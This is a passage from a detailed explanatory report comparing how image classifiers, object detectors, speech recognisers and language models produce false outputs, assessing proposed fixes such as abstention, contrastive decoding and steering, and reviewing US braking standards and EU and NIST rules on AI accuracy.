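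The image autoencoders were also barely sparse. If the counts are averages per patch, as is usual, the layer 6 autoencoder used an average of 966 features to describe each patch's 768 numbers. There is therefore little reason to treat each active feature as a separate concept.

An autoencoder learns short descriptions of frequent patterns, so it needs more features to describe an unusual one. Those extra features don't have to represent imagined objects. Similarly, scrambled text compresses to a larger file than the original text, even though the compression program adds no content.

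Most of the image work measures features rather than false outputs. The exception is in the appendix, where Suresh and colleagues used the number of active features in layer 6 to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. Given one mislabelled photograph and one correctly labelled one, their predictor would pick out the mislabelled one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For scrambled pictures the figure was 61 percent. The count therefore predicts errors only weakly, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the features would prevent the errors.

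### Unfaithful summaries

The evidence about false outputs in text comes from a third model, Gemma 2B-IT, a small chatbot from Google. Suresh and colleagues asked it to summarise 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful). They then tried to predict each score from the features that the article activated in Gemma before it started writing the summary.

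Features from layer 11 worked best, accounting for about 27 percent of the variation in scores on articles the predictor hadn't seen (R² = 0.271). In 73 percent of cases, they also correctly predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median. Features from layer 18 were no better than chance.

To test whether the features caused the errors, the researchers set the ten most important of layer 11's 16,384 features to zero while Gemma summarised the articles again. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 among the 252 articles whose summaries had scored worst, about a quarter of the total.

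Some of this fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time. Suppose all the articles are equally hard, and a quarter of the summaries score 0.9 while the rest score 0.3. The worst quarter then averages 0.9. Any change that makes Gemma write new summaries of those articles will lower the average to 0.45, because only a quarter of the new ones will score 0.9.

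Gemma ran without randomness, so repeating the run would have produced the same summaries, but suppressing any ten features might have changed the wording enough to have this effect. Suresh and colleagues could have checked this by suppressing ten random features or by reporting the scores of the other three quarters. Those scores would rise if the change had only reshuffled good and bad summaries. They describe neither check, so we don't know how much of the 0.19 improvement came from the features they chose.

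The score measures more than false statements. One of the paper's examples is an article about a schoolboy with cancer, which Gemma first summarised as a reminder to stay positive. That summary was vague rather than clearly false, and the paper's notes criticise it for leaving out the illness. With the features suppressed, Gemma wrote a specific summary and the score improved by 0.74. In another example, suppression removed an invented completion date for a review of care homes in Wales.

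*Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute where the researchers work, describes the method as "ready for deployment". That is premature, because the worst summaries still averaged 0.72 after the intervention and the method hadn't passed these checks.

### The missing links

The three experiments don't establish a single causal chain. CLIP and Pythia activated more features when their inputs were scrambled, but Gemma was given ordinary, unscrambled articles. The researchers predicted Gemma's errors from which features were active, not how many. They also fitted a new predictor for each set of questions, so they didn't show that the same features predict different kinds of error even within Gemma, let alone in an image model.

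The models are also small, with at most about two billion parameters. Using sparse autoencoders on several kinds of model doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's invented transcripts by adjusting sparse autoencoder features, but those features came from Whisper's own encoder and have no established counterpart in CLIP or Gemma.

A follow-up from the same group, *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), closes one of the gaps by measuring extra features and false outputs in the same model on the same inputs. The researchers added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With errors in 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent. As the researchers added more errors, the number of active features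 in Llama rose and its accuracy fell. But misspelt words could make a question both harder to answer and harder for an autoencoder to describe, without the extra features causing the wrong answers.

The follow-up also tests a correction. The researchers gave Llama passages that a speech recogniser had transcribed with mistakes, and trained it to represent them with features more like those for the clean passages. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent. But it rose almost as much on the clean passages, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent. The clean passages had no transcription mistakes to correct for, so most of the gain probably came from something else.

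*At the Edge of Understanding* covers only language models, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link to images. A search found no independent replications of either paper.

### Falling back on a default guess

Another candidate for a common mechanism comes from studying outputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, asked what a network would predict if it had to give the same answer to every input. The best such answer is the constant f that minimises the average training loss:

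(1/N) × [L(f, y_1) + L(f, y_2) + ... + L(f, y_N)]

Here y_1 to y_N are the correct answers in the training data, and L is the penalty for predicting f when the answer is y. For an image classifier, the best constant prediction assigns each label its share of the training data, which is 10 percent each for ten equally common labels. This prediction is a pure prior because it ignores the input.

The researchers tested networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards this constant.

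They explain the drift by how each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. The weights respond most strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants mostly determine the output. In the small image networks they examined, the constants alone produced something close to the best single guess that doesn't depend on the input.

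Suppose the example classifier for cats, dogs and horses has equal constants for the three labels, and a clear photograph of a dog adds −4, 5 and −1 to their scores. Softmax then gives dog a probability of 99.7 percent. If an unfamiliar picture adds only a twentieth as much to each score, the probabilities are 27 percent for cat, 42 percent for dog and 31 percent for horse.

This is compatible with the static-like picture that a classifier confidently labelled a lion, and with Hein and colleagues' proof about high confidence far from the training data, although it seems to contradict them. In the same formula, the scores are the input's signal plus the constants. Hein and colleagues made the signal larger by multiplying the input, whereas Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs usually make it smaller.

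Their exceptions support this reading. Handwritten digits altered by an adversarial attack produced a larger internal signal than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A network's estimates of people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when noise was added. Noise strengthened the network's internal signal and raised its estimates, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. The "lion" came from a search for high confidence, which would favour unusual pictures that produce a strong signal. An input's unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to predict whether a classifier's confidence will be low or too high.

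### The default in language models

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar default in the language model Llama 2 7B. They proposed that when fine-tuning (further training on examples of how to answer) includes questions the model can't answer, the model learns a blind guess that suits those questions on average, and later gives the same guess to other unfamiliar questions.

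They tested this by changing only the answers to the unfamiliar questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, those answers were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model increasingly split its probability between B and C as the questions became less familiar, but it still chose among all four letters on familiar ones.

A model trained on true answers to every trivia question gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the true answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that answer to unfamiliar questions instead of a false one. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on questions chosen regardless of familiarity. It said "I don't know" about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so abstention depended on which training questions had that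 answer.

The default also depended on the rewards. In one multiple-choice test, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining had no penalty.

A default guess can look very different in a classifier and a language model. A classifier's uncertainty is visible when it gives ten labels 10 percent each, but a language model that is equally uncertain about a birthday may still write one definite date. Whisper's stock phrases also look like default guesses because they depend little on the sound, though neither of these studies tested a speech recogniser.

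A default guess is a better candidate for a shared cause than a rise in the number of features, because the researchers predicted particular false outputs in advance and changed them by changing the training. But it describes the models' behaviour better than it explains their internal workings. The measurements of a shrinking signal come from image networks, and Kang and colleagues didn't look for one in Llama. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that uncertainty inside language models breaks up into separate patterns instead of converging on a single state for abstaining, which suggests that the internal process may differ from the one in image networks. A default guess also can't explain errors caused by a lidar reflection or an adversarial attack, where the misleading signal is real.

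The two lines of research may conflict. When inputs were unfamiliar, Suresh and colleagues found more active features, while Kang and colleagues found a weaker signal. Both findings could be true, because the feature count gives weakly and strongly active features equal weight, and the signal shrank mainly in later layers. Neither group measured both the number of active features and the signal strength in the same network.

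### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would start with false outputs rather than noise. Researchers would collect pairs of similar inputs for an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a language model, with one input in each pair producing a false output and the other a correct one. They would measure the number of active features and the strength of the signal on every input, and use one system to set a rule for predicting errors, such as a signal below a certain fraction of its normal strength. Then they would apply the rule to the other two systems without refitting it. If each system needed a new rule, that would be evidence against a common mechanism.

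The researchers would also have to change the suspected cause. Strengthening a weak signal or removing surplus features should prevent false outputs in all three systems, and weakening the signal or adding surplus features should produce them on inputs the systems normally handle well. The changes would have to stay within the range that occurs naturally, and equally large changes to random features should have less effect. To rule out regression to the mean, the researchers would report results for all the inputs, not just the worst. They would also count any new misses.

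A single model that takes pictures, sound and text would make the comparison easier, because its internal activity has the same form for all three. But the three kinds of input pass through many of the same weights, so finding a shared mechanism in that model wouldn't show that Whisper and a separately trained gun detector fail in the same way.

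## Which fixes carry over from one system to another

Fixes are a rougher test of a shared cause than that experiment would be, but engineers have already tried many of them. If two kinds of false output have the same cause, a method that prevents one should also reduce the other. Engineers must refit the method to each system, so only the general procedure has to carry over. They must also measure how much it increases missed objects, lost speech or refused answers.

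### Training on cases where the right output is nothing

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried to stop YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, from reporting objects in pictures that contained nothing on its list. They asked a language model to suggest things that resemble the listed objects, checked the suggestions by hand and collected about 2,000 pictures of these lookalikes. They then trained the detector for another 20 rounds on the new pictures and the original ones together, with a penalty for any detection in the new pictures:

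total penalty = penalty on original pictures + λ × penalty on lookalikes

The constant λ sets how much the lookalikes count. On test pictures of other lookalikes, the version for driving made 708 false detections before this training and 145 afterwards. The usual measure of accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point. The same training also cut false detections in two detectors with different designs, from 2,576 to 394 in Faster R-CNN and from 3,145 to 967 in RT-DETR.

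A one-point drop in accuracy can hide a larger rise in missed objects. Before retraining Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues made it discard anything it scored as most likely to be background. On driving pictures, this also lowered the accuracy measure by about 1 point, but the share of real objects the detector found fell from 72 to 64 percent.

The lookalikes are also real objects. If a detector reports a horse as a pedestrian, this training teaches it to treat the horse as background, but a car still has to stop for a horse. The training would probably do little to prevent false detections from laser reflections, because a reflected car has the shape of a real one.

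The same method works on speech recognisers, but it can make them miss real speech. Training Whisper on noise with empty transcripts makes it write less, but of the five versions that Zolkepli compared, the one that wrote least produced nothing for 58 percent of clips of repeated speech. Adding examples in which someone actually says the suspect phrases reduced this kind of loss. Similarly, Kang, Wallace and colleagues got the language model Llama 2 to decline the right questions only when they had attached "I don't know" to training questions that it couldn't answer. The training seems to work best when it contrasts similar cases that need different outputs.

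These systems may need such training for a similar reason: ordinary training data contain few cases where the right output is nothing. Zolkepli searched collections of audio for clips on which Whisper got stuck in a loop or wrote words when nobody was speaking. It did so on 54.7 percent of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube sound, but on only 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech, whose makers had cut the recordings down to the speech. Developers also train newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented ones. Zolkepli argues that the new models therefore never learn that such transcripts are wrong.

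### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a filter that rejects unfamiliar objects, without changing the detector. One filter that Wu and colleagues tested compares the detector's internal activity for an object with its activity for training objects, and rejects the object if even the closest matches are very different. It cut the original driving detector's false detections from 708 to 297, and the retrained detector's from 145 to 78. At the setting they used, it also rejects about 5 percent of detections on ordinary pictures.

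Another filter, the energy score, is common in work on image classifiers, and researchers have since tried it on detectors and language models. In its simplest form, for output scores z_1 to z_k, it is

E = −ln[exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_k)]

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The classifier's scores for the teapot, −9 for cat, −5 for dog and −8 for horse, give an energy of 4.9. Scores of 1, 5 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities but an energy of −5.1, because energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores.

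The energy score has not carried over well. With the threshold set to keep 95 percent of ordinary detections, it accepted 90 percent of the retrained driving detector's false detections, compared with 54 percent for the nearest-match filter. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the energy score with other ways to detect false answers from language models. The paper's own method measures how strongly the model's activity for the answer depends on its activity for the question. It did about 29 percent better on average than the best older check that needs only one answer.

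Checks for unfamiliar inputs have limited use, partly because they can't catch errors that arise on familiar ones. A language model asked for a stranger's birthday may make up a date, because the question has a familiar form and only the answer is missing. A perception system may likewise report a reflection of a car as a real car, because the reflection looks familiar too.

### Abstaining below a confidence level

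In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose an image classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs, a risk of 10 percent at full coverage. If it answers only when it is at least 80 percent confident, it labels 800 photographs and gets 24 wrong, a risk of 3 percent at 80 percent coverage. But if it were just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the risk would stay at about 10 percent at any threshold. This can happen even when the classifier is calibrated, just as a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

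The rule can be applied to any confidence score, but some scores work much better than others. A threshold would accept the static-like image classified as a lion with 99.99 percent confidence, and the "thank you" that Whisper transcribed from engine noise with high confidence. Chatterjee and colleagues cite evidence that language models also tend to assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Whisper's no-speech probability is more useful, because a stricter threshold on it removed many invented transcripts and little real speech.

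A model can also have a low error rate mostly because it declines to answer many questions. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, tested ten models that answer questions about recordings, using 12,000 questions designed to mislead them. When the questions asked for outside knowledge related to everyday sounds, only 15.2 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's replies contained a false claim, but the model declined to answer about three quarters of these questions. If none of the refusals contained a false claim, about 60 percent of its remaining replies did. Many of the refusals were right, since some questions asked for details that nobody could establish, such as which microphone had recorded a clip.

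Abstaining suits a car much less well, because each detection that falls below the threshold is a possible miss.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

When a model's stated confidence is unreliable, users can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If p_1 to p_m are the shares of answers in each group, then

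H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + ... + p_m ln p_m)

Ten answers that all name Paris in different words form one group, so the entropy H is 0. Ten different birthdays form ten groups, and H is ln 10, or about 2.3. The system declines to answer if H is above a chosen limit.

Semantic entropy works well for errors like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for the same person. It misses a false answer that the model gives every time, and it can reject a question that has several good answers. It also multiplies the computation needed. Chatterjee and colleagues' method needs only one answer. In their comparison, it was slightly more accurate on average than the best repeated-answer check and took about half the time.

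Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of two Whisper transcripts of each recording was a simple version of this check, and it too could not detect errors that were repeated. The nearest equivalent in a car is the rule that an object must appear in several frames, but a lasting reflection can satisfy that rule. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so engineers would have to alter the picture slightly or train several classifiers to get answers worth comparing.

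### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding is aimed directly at the suspected common cause, a prior overriding the evidence. It tries to subtract what the model would say without the input. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, give the formula for the new score of each possible next token in an image-describing model:

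z_new = (1 + α) × z_with − α × z_without

Here z_with is the token's score with the real input, z_without is its score with a damaged or missing input, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose that with the picture of Snow White and six dwarfs, the model gives "seven" a score of 5 and "six" a score of 4.6, and that without the picture the scores are 6 and 2. With α = 1, the new scores are 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for "seven" and 2 × 4.6 − 2 = 7.2 for "six", so the correct number now has the higher score.

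Real models often don't behave like this. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that a noisy picture made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often to questions about objects, instead of bringing out false reports. Subtracting those scores therefore pushed its answers towards "yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on a set of POPE questions where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9 to 78.0 percent on another set where the model already said "yes" too often.

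Bendre and colleagues found the same problem in questions where LLaVA-1.5 had reported an object that wasn't in the picture. The noise-based correction pushed 96.5 percent of these false answers further towards "yes". The three contrastive methods they tested had mostly just moved the threshold for answering "yes", and all three were less accurate than adding the same constant to the "yes" score for every question, whatever the picture showed.

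Contrastive decoding did no better on written descriptions. When LLaVA chose its words by random sampling, 57.4 percent of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Noise-based contrast gave 57.2 percent, and choosing the most likely token each time gave 50.0 percent. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with random numbers of a similar size, the figure was 51.4 percent. Contrastive methods usually also exclude unlikely tokens, and that rule accounts for most of their apparent benefit. The study covers three fairly small models and analyzes the internal activity of only one.

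The results for sound are more encouraging. Soi and colleagues tried four contrastive methods on eight open models. The one designed for audio removes the recording completely to get the second set of scores. It reduced false claims in all eight models, though by very different amounts:

| Method | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| Remove the recording (from audio) | 32.8% | 35.9% |
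| Add noise (from images) | 49.3% | 38.3% |
| Compare the model's layers (from text) | 45.9% | 38.5% |

The other text-based method had mixed results, and both methods made all eight models worse at answering questions about the content of speech recordings. Even within audio, *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) argues that different tasks need different ways of damaging the recording.

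Soi and colleagues count an honest refusal as correct, so the falling error rates don't show how many useful answers were lost. A comparison with a constant shift, as in Bendre and colleagues' experiment, would help show whether the audio method removes a prior.

The formula also shows which errors the method can't fix. *TAD* (2026) uses a silent recording to get the second set of scores. If Whisper invents a sentence for a recording that is already silent, the two sets are the same, so every score stays unchanged, since (1 + α)z − αz = z. The method can't be applied to a question about a birthday, because there is no picture or recording to remove. Subtraction would favour a phantom object caused by a laser reflection, because the object appears only when the sensor data are present.

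### Steering

Steering has carried over as a technique. Researchers have used it to reduce invented transcripts from Whisper and reports of absent objects from image-describing models. There is less convincing evidence that suppressing ten features reduced unfaithful summaries from Gemma. But each team had to search for new features or components to steer, and these can differ even between two sizes of the same model.

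Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that Whisper's decoder both writes the transcript and estimates whether there is any speech, which is why their edit could work through Whisper's own filter. Image-describing models usually have no single token that means "nothing to report", so this fix has no obvious equivalent in them.

The costs vary as well, from a small loss of accuracy in image-describing models to lost speech in Whisper and needless refusals in Gemma.

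### A second source of evidence

Some fixes depend on adding a second source of evidence. Suppose a car's camera and lidar each report a false object in 1 percent of scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car acts only when both report the object, false alarms fall to 0.01 percent. But if each sensor finds 95 percent of real objects, the car will act on only about 90 percent of them (0.95 × 0.95), so the share of missed objects roughly doubles. If the car acts when either sensor reports an object, misses fall to 0.25 percent but false alarms nearly double.

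Melotti and colleagues describe earlier work in which combining camera and lidar detections removed false positives and performed up to 9.87 percent better than lidar alone, depending on the type of object. Combining sensors helps most when they fail in different ways. A camera could correct a radar error such as detecting an overpass as an obstacle, but a mirror might cause errors in both a camera and a lidar.

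For Whisper, a separate speech detector can remove stretches of sound without speech before transcription, but it will also remove any faint speech it misses. Some developers instead delete stock phrases from the finished transcript. In Zolkepli's test, 53.6 percent of large-v3's output for clips without speech exactly matched a phrase on a long list, so deleting the matches would leave almost half of the invented text. About a fifth of the output for clips with speech also matched, so deletion would presumably remove some correct text too.

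Document retrieval can give a language model a fact it never learned, but in Kim and colleagues' tests, outside knowledge helped less with confabulations than with other errors. A model that may answer only from retrieved documents will also refuse some questions it could have answered correctly from memory.

### Fixes compared across systems

In the table, "works" means the fix greatly reduced errors with small measured drawbacks, "partly" means it helped with only some errors or had large drawbacks, and "fails" means it did no better than a simple control. "Untested" means only that none of the studies named so far tested the combination.

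| Fix | Image classifiers | Object detectors | Speech recognisers | Image-describing models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cases with nothing to report | partly | works (lookalikes) | partly | partly | partly |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | partly | partly | untested | untested | partly |
| Abstaining at low confidence | partly | partly | partly | untested | partly |
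| Checking repeated answers | untested | partly (repeated frames) | partly | untested | partly |
| Contrastive decoding | untested | untested | untested | fails | untested |
| Steering | untested | untested | partly | works (yes/no questions) | partly |
| Second source of evidence | untested | partly (second sensor) | partly (speech detector) | untested | partly (documents) |

The table has no column for models that answer questions about sound, but contrastive decoding partly works for them. The evidence for second sources is the most limited, because little of it measures both false outputs and drawbacks.

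### Research priorities

Pooling research on uncertainty and abstention across these systems would have some clear advantages. All of them need a way to report nothing when they should, and risk-coverage curves can score most of them the same way. The same testing mistakes also recur. Neuhaus and Hein found many wrong labels in the POPE benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that up to 13 percent of the objects in test sets of supposedly unfamiliar pictures belonged to categories the detectors were meant to recognize, so earlier studies had counted some correct detections as errors. Without pooling, separate teams may each have to discover such problems for themselves.

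*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that produce text, images and video, covers hallucination, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs in separate chapters, then discusses the links between them at the end.

The case for separate work is that uncertainty is often not the underlying problem. A better confidence score won't supply a missing birthday or correct the false position produced by a reflected laser pulse. Bouferroum and colleagues used geometry and brightness measurements to remove most of a reflection's points, a method that would be useless for a chatbot. Even closely related systems can need different treatment. Wu and colleagues had to change how Faster R-CNN used its background score before they could apply their training recipe to it. A joint research programme might also treat abstention as the safe choice everywhere,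 which would be a serious mistake for a car.

The table supports sharing tests more than sharing fixes. Contrastive decoding, which most directly targets a prior overriding the evidence, has the weakest record with images and an uneven one with sound. Training on cases with nothing to report is the only fix that helped to some degree in all five kinds of system. That is weak evidence of a common cause, since training on corrected examples tends to change any learned system, but it is a good reason to share methods for building the examples.

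A small shared programme could build matched pairs of cases, such as silence and a spoken "thank you", or a question a model can answer and one it can't. It could also require every team to report both false outputs and lost correct outputs. Most of the money would still be better spent on separate work on sensors, decoders and factual recall. Shared work should get a larger share if one of the untested combinations works, particularly if a check developed for one system works on another with only a new threshold.

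## How safety rules define a false output

Shared tests for false outputs would matter more if regulators required them, but a regulator would first need a legal definition of a false output. Existing definitions vary widely in precision. An engineer can use an accelerometer to check whether a vehicle meets the US limit on false braking. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and largely lets developers choose how to measure it.

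### The US braking standard

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its software predicts a crash and the driver hasn't reacted enough. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which sets minimum performance for these systems in new cars and light trucks. The eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, has the current text under the title *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

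A car that approaches a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h must stop without touching it, even if the driver never brakes. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies at up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, and some of these tests take place in near-total darkness.

The same standard limits braking when nothing is in the way. In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that road crews put over holes. In the other, it drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary dummy cars. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the peak deceleration, beyond any braking by the driver. Two seconds of braking just below this limit would slow a car by nearly 18 km/h.

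Together, these tests constrain the decision threshold from both sides. If a car travelling at speed v starts to brake t seconds before it would hit a stationary object, it can stop in time only if

deceleration ≥ v / (2t)

At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), a car that starts braking 1.5 seconds before impact must decelerate at 7.4 metres per second squared, about 0.76 g, to stop in time. At 1.1 seconds it needs slightly more than 1 g, about the limit of the tyres' grip on the test track. The software therefore has to recognise the stopped car at least 1.1 seconds ahead, and in practice earlier, and it has to reject the steel plate at the same distance.

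Suppose the software puts the probability of a real obstacle at 90 percent for the stopped car and 60 percent for the plate. The system passes both tests with any threshold between those two values. If the software puts both at 70 percent, the system fails one of the tests at every threshold, and the carmaker has to improve the detection. NHTSA can reject such a system without deciding how many false stops are as bad as one crash, a decision the threshold rule would require.

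Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted the limit on false braking to be zero, because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could distract a driver. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA refuses because testers can't easily separate very light braking from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

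### What two scenarios leave out

NHTSA concedes that the two false-braking tests are "by no means comprehensive". The standard also excludes some likely causes of false braking from the tests. For example, testers don't drive under bridges or overhead signs, which car radars can mistake for obstacles. The tests must also take place on a dry road, without rain or fog.

Honda gave the example of a road that curves left with a car parked on the right, outside the lane but directly ahead of the approaching driver. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system can work out the shape of the road. UN Regulation 152, an international braking standard, includes false-braking tests on a curve and during a turn. NHTSA agreed these were relevant real-world conditions but kept its own two tests.

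Both US false-braking tests take place in daylight, while several pedestrian tests are done in the dark. A carmaker whose system has trouble detecting the dummy at night could lower the detection threshold at night only. The car would then brake for more shadows and reflections after dark, and no test in the standard would detect the change. There is a similar gap at high speeds, because the system must work at up to 145 km/h but the false-braking tests only go up to 80 km/h.

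A pass is also weak evidence of how often a car brakes falsely. Testers run each of the two scenarios with and without driver braking, which makes four versions. If each version were run once, a car that brakes falsely at random in one run out of ten would pass all four 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). NHTSA can repeat a test and expects the car to pass every time. But showing with 95 percent confidence that a car brakes falsely in fewer than one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without false braking.

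Several carmakers and suppliers opposed the two false-braking tests. The industry group ASC argued that engineers could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses these tests were designed to find. NHTSA answered that the tests would stop old faults from returning in new technology. It also warned that a car with excessive false braking may have a safety defect even if it passes the tests.

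NHTSA used this power over defects in its Tesla investigation. In a typical complaint, the car slowed at about 0.35 g, which is over the limit in FMVSS 127. In the eCFR text, that limit covers any automatic braking by the vehicle, at any available cruise control setting. A car that slowed this much for a steel plate would therefore fail, but it would pass if it did so only for shadows.

NHTSA considered two replacements for the false-braking tests. One would have required carmakers to keep documents showing they had followed recognised engineering standards for preventing false braking. The other would have required cars to record data from significant automatic braking, such as braking that cut speed by more than 20 km/h. The parts maker Bosch objected that a recorder can't determine whether the software's decision was reasonable given the sensor data. Volkswagen said judging this would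 usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store.

NHTSA rejected both replacements, partly because it can already demand such information during an investigation. Recording would still have been a useful addition, since a track test can't measure how often false braking occurs on real roads. A 20 km/h trigger would have missed the mildest Tesla slowdowns, which were about 16 km/h.

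### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. Most would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small manufacturers until 2032. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the agency must still consider public comments before making a final decision.

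NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA was more optimistic when it adopted the standard in 2024, because at least one of six 2023 models had met all the pedestrian requirements. That result showed that the standard could be met, but not that most carmakers were ready to meet it.

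The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). In 2024 NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year. Manufacturers already fit automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary agreement, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. But that agreement covers only low speeds, below those at which most deaths and injuries occur.

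If NHTSA adopts the delay, most new cars will have automatic braking but won't have to pass a federal test for false braking for another two years, although the agency can still act against defects.

NHTSA has also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The request could revive an argument from 2024, when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, wanted NHTSA to allow some low-speed contact with the pedestrian dummy. A car could then wait for better evidence before braking, which the Alliance said would reduce false alarms. NHTSA refused because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

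The Alliance's argument is plausible, since waiting reduces brief false detections, but it needs figures to support it. Carmakers could report false activations per million kilometres, along with light conditions, deceleration and the distance to the vehicle behind. If the figures showed a serious problem at night, NHTSA could add false-braking tests in the dark before considering whether to permit contact with pedestrians.

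### Rules for generated text

US guidance on generated text sets no limit comparable to the 0.25 g one. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, AI 600-1, lists confabulation as one of 12 risks. NIST defines it as confidently presented false content, and includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. The definition covers an invented birthday as well as a summary that misstates its source.

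AI 600-1 is voluntary. It suggests actions such as checking the sources and citations in a model's output, which would have exposed the invented cases the US lawyer cited. But NIST doesn't set a maximum rate of confabulation or a standard test for measuring it, so two companies could follow the guidance and publish figures that aren't comparable.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions to declare that level and the metrics used. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy. *Robustness and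 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness.

A system can score well on one metric and badly on another. If one in 10,000 objects that pass a school camera is a gun, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99 percent accurate, even though it misses every gun. For text, a developer could declare the share of questions answered correctly, which favours guessing, or the share of replies containing a false claim, which favours refusing to answer.

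An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

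A general chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act just because it invents facts. A tool intended to help judges research the law is high-risk, so the same invented court case could fall under Article 15 in a judge's software but not in a lawyer's ordinary chatbot. A separate duty requires providers of text generators more generally to mark their output as artificially generated, but not to ensure that it is true. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

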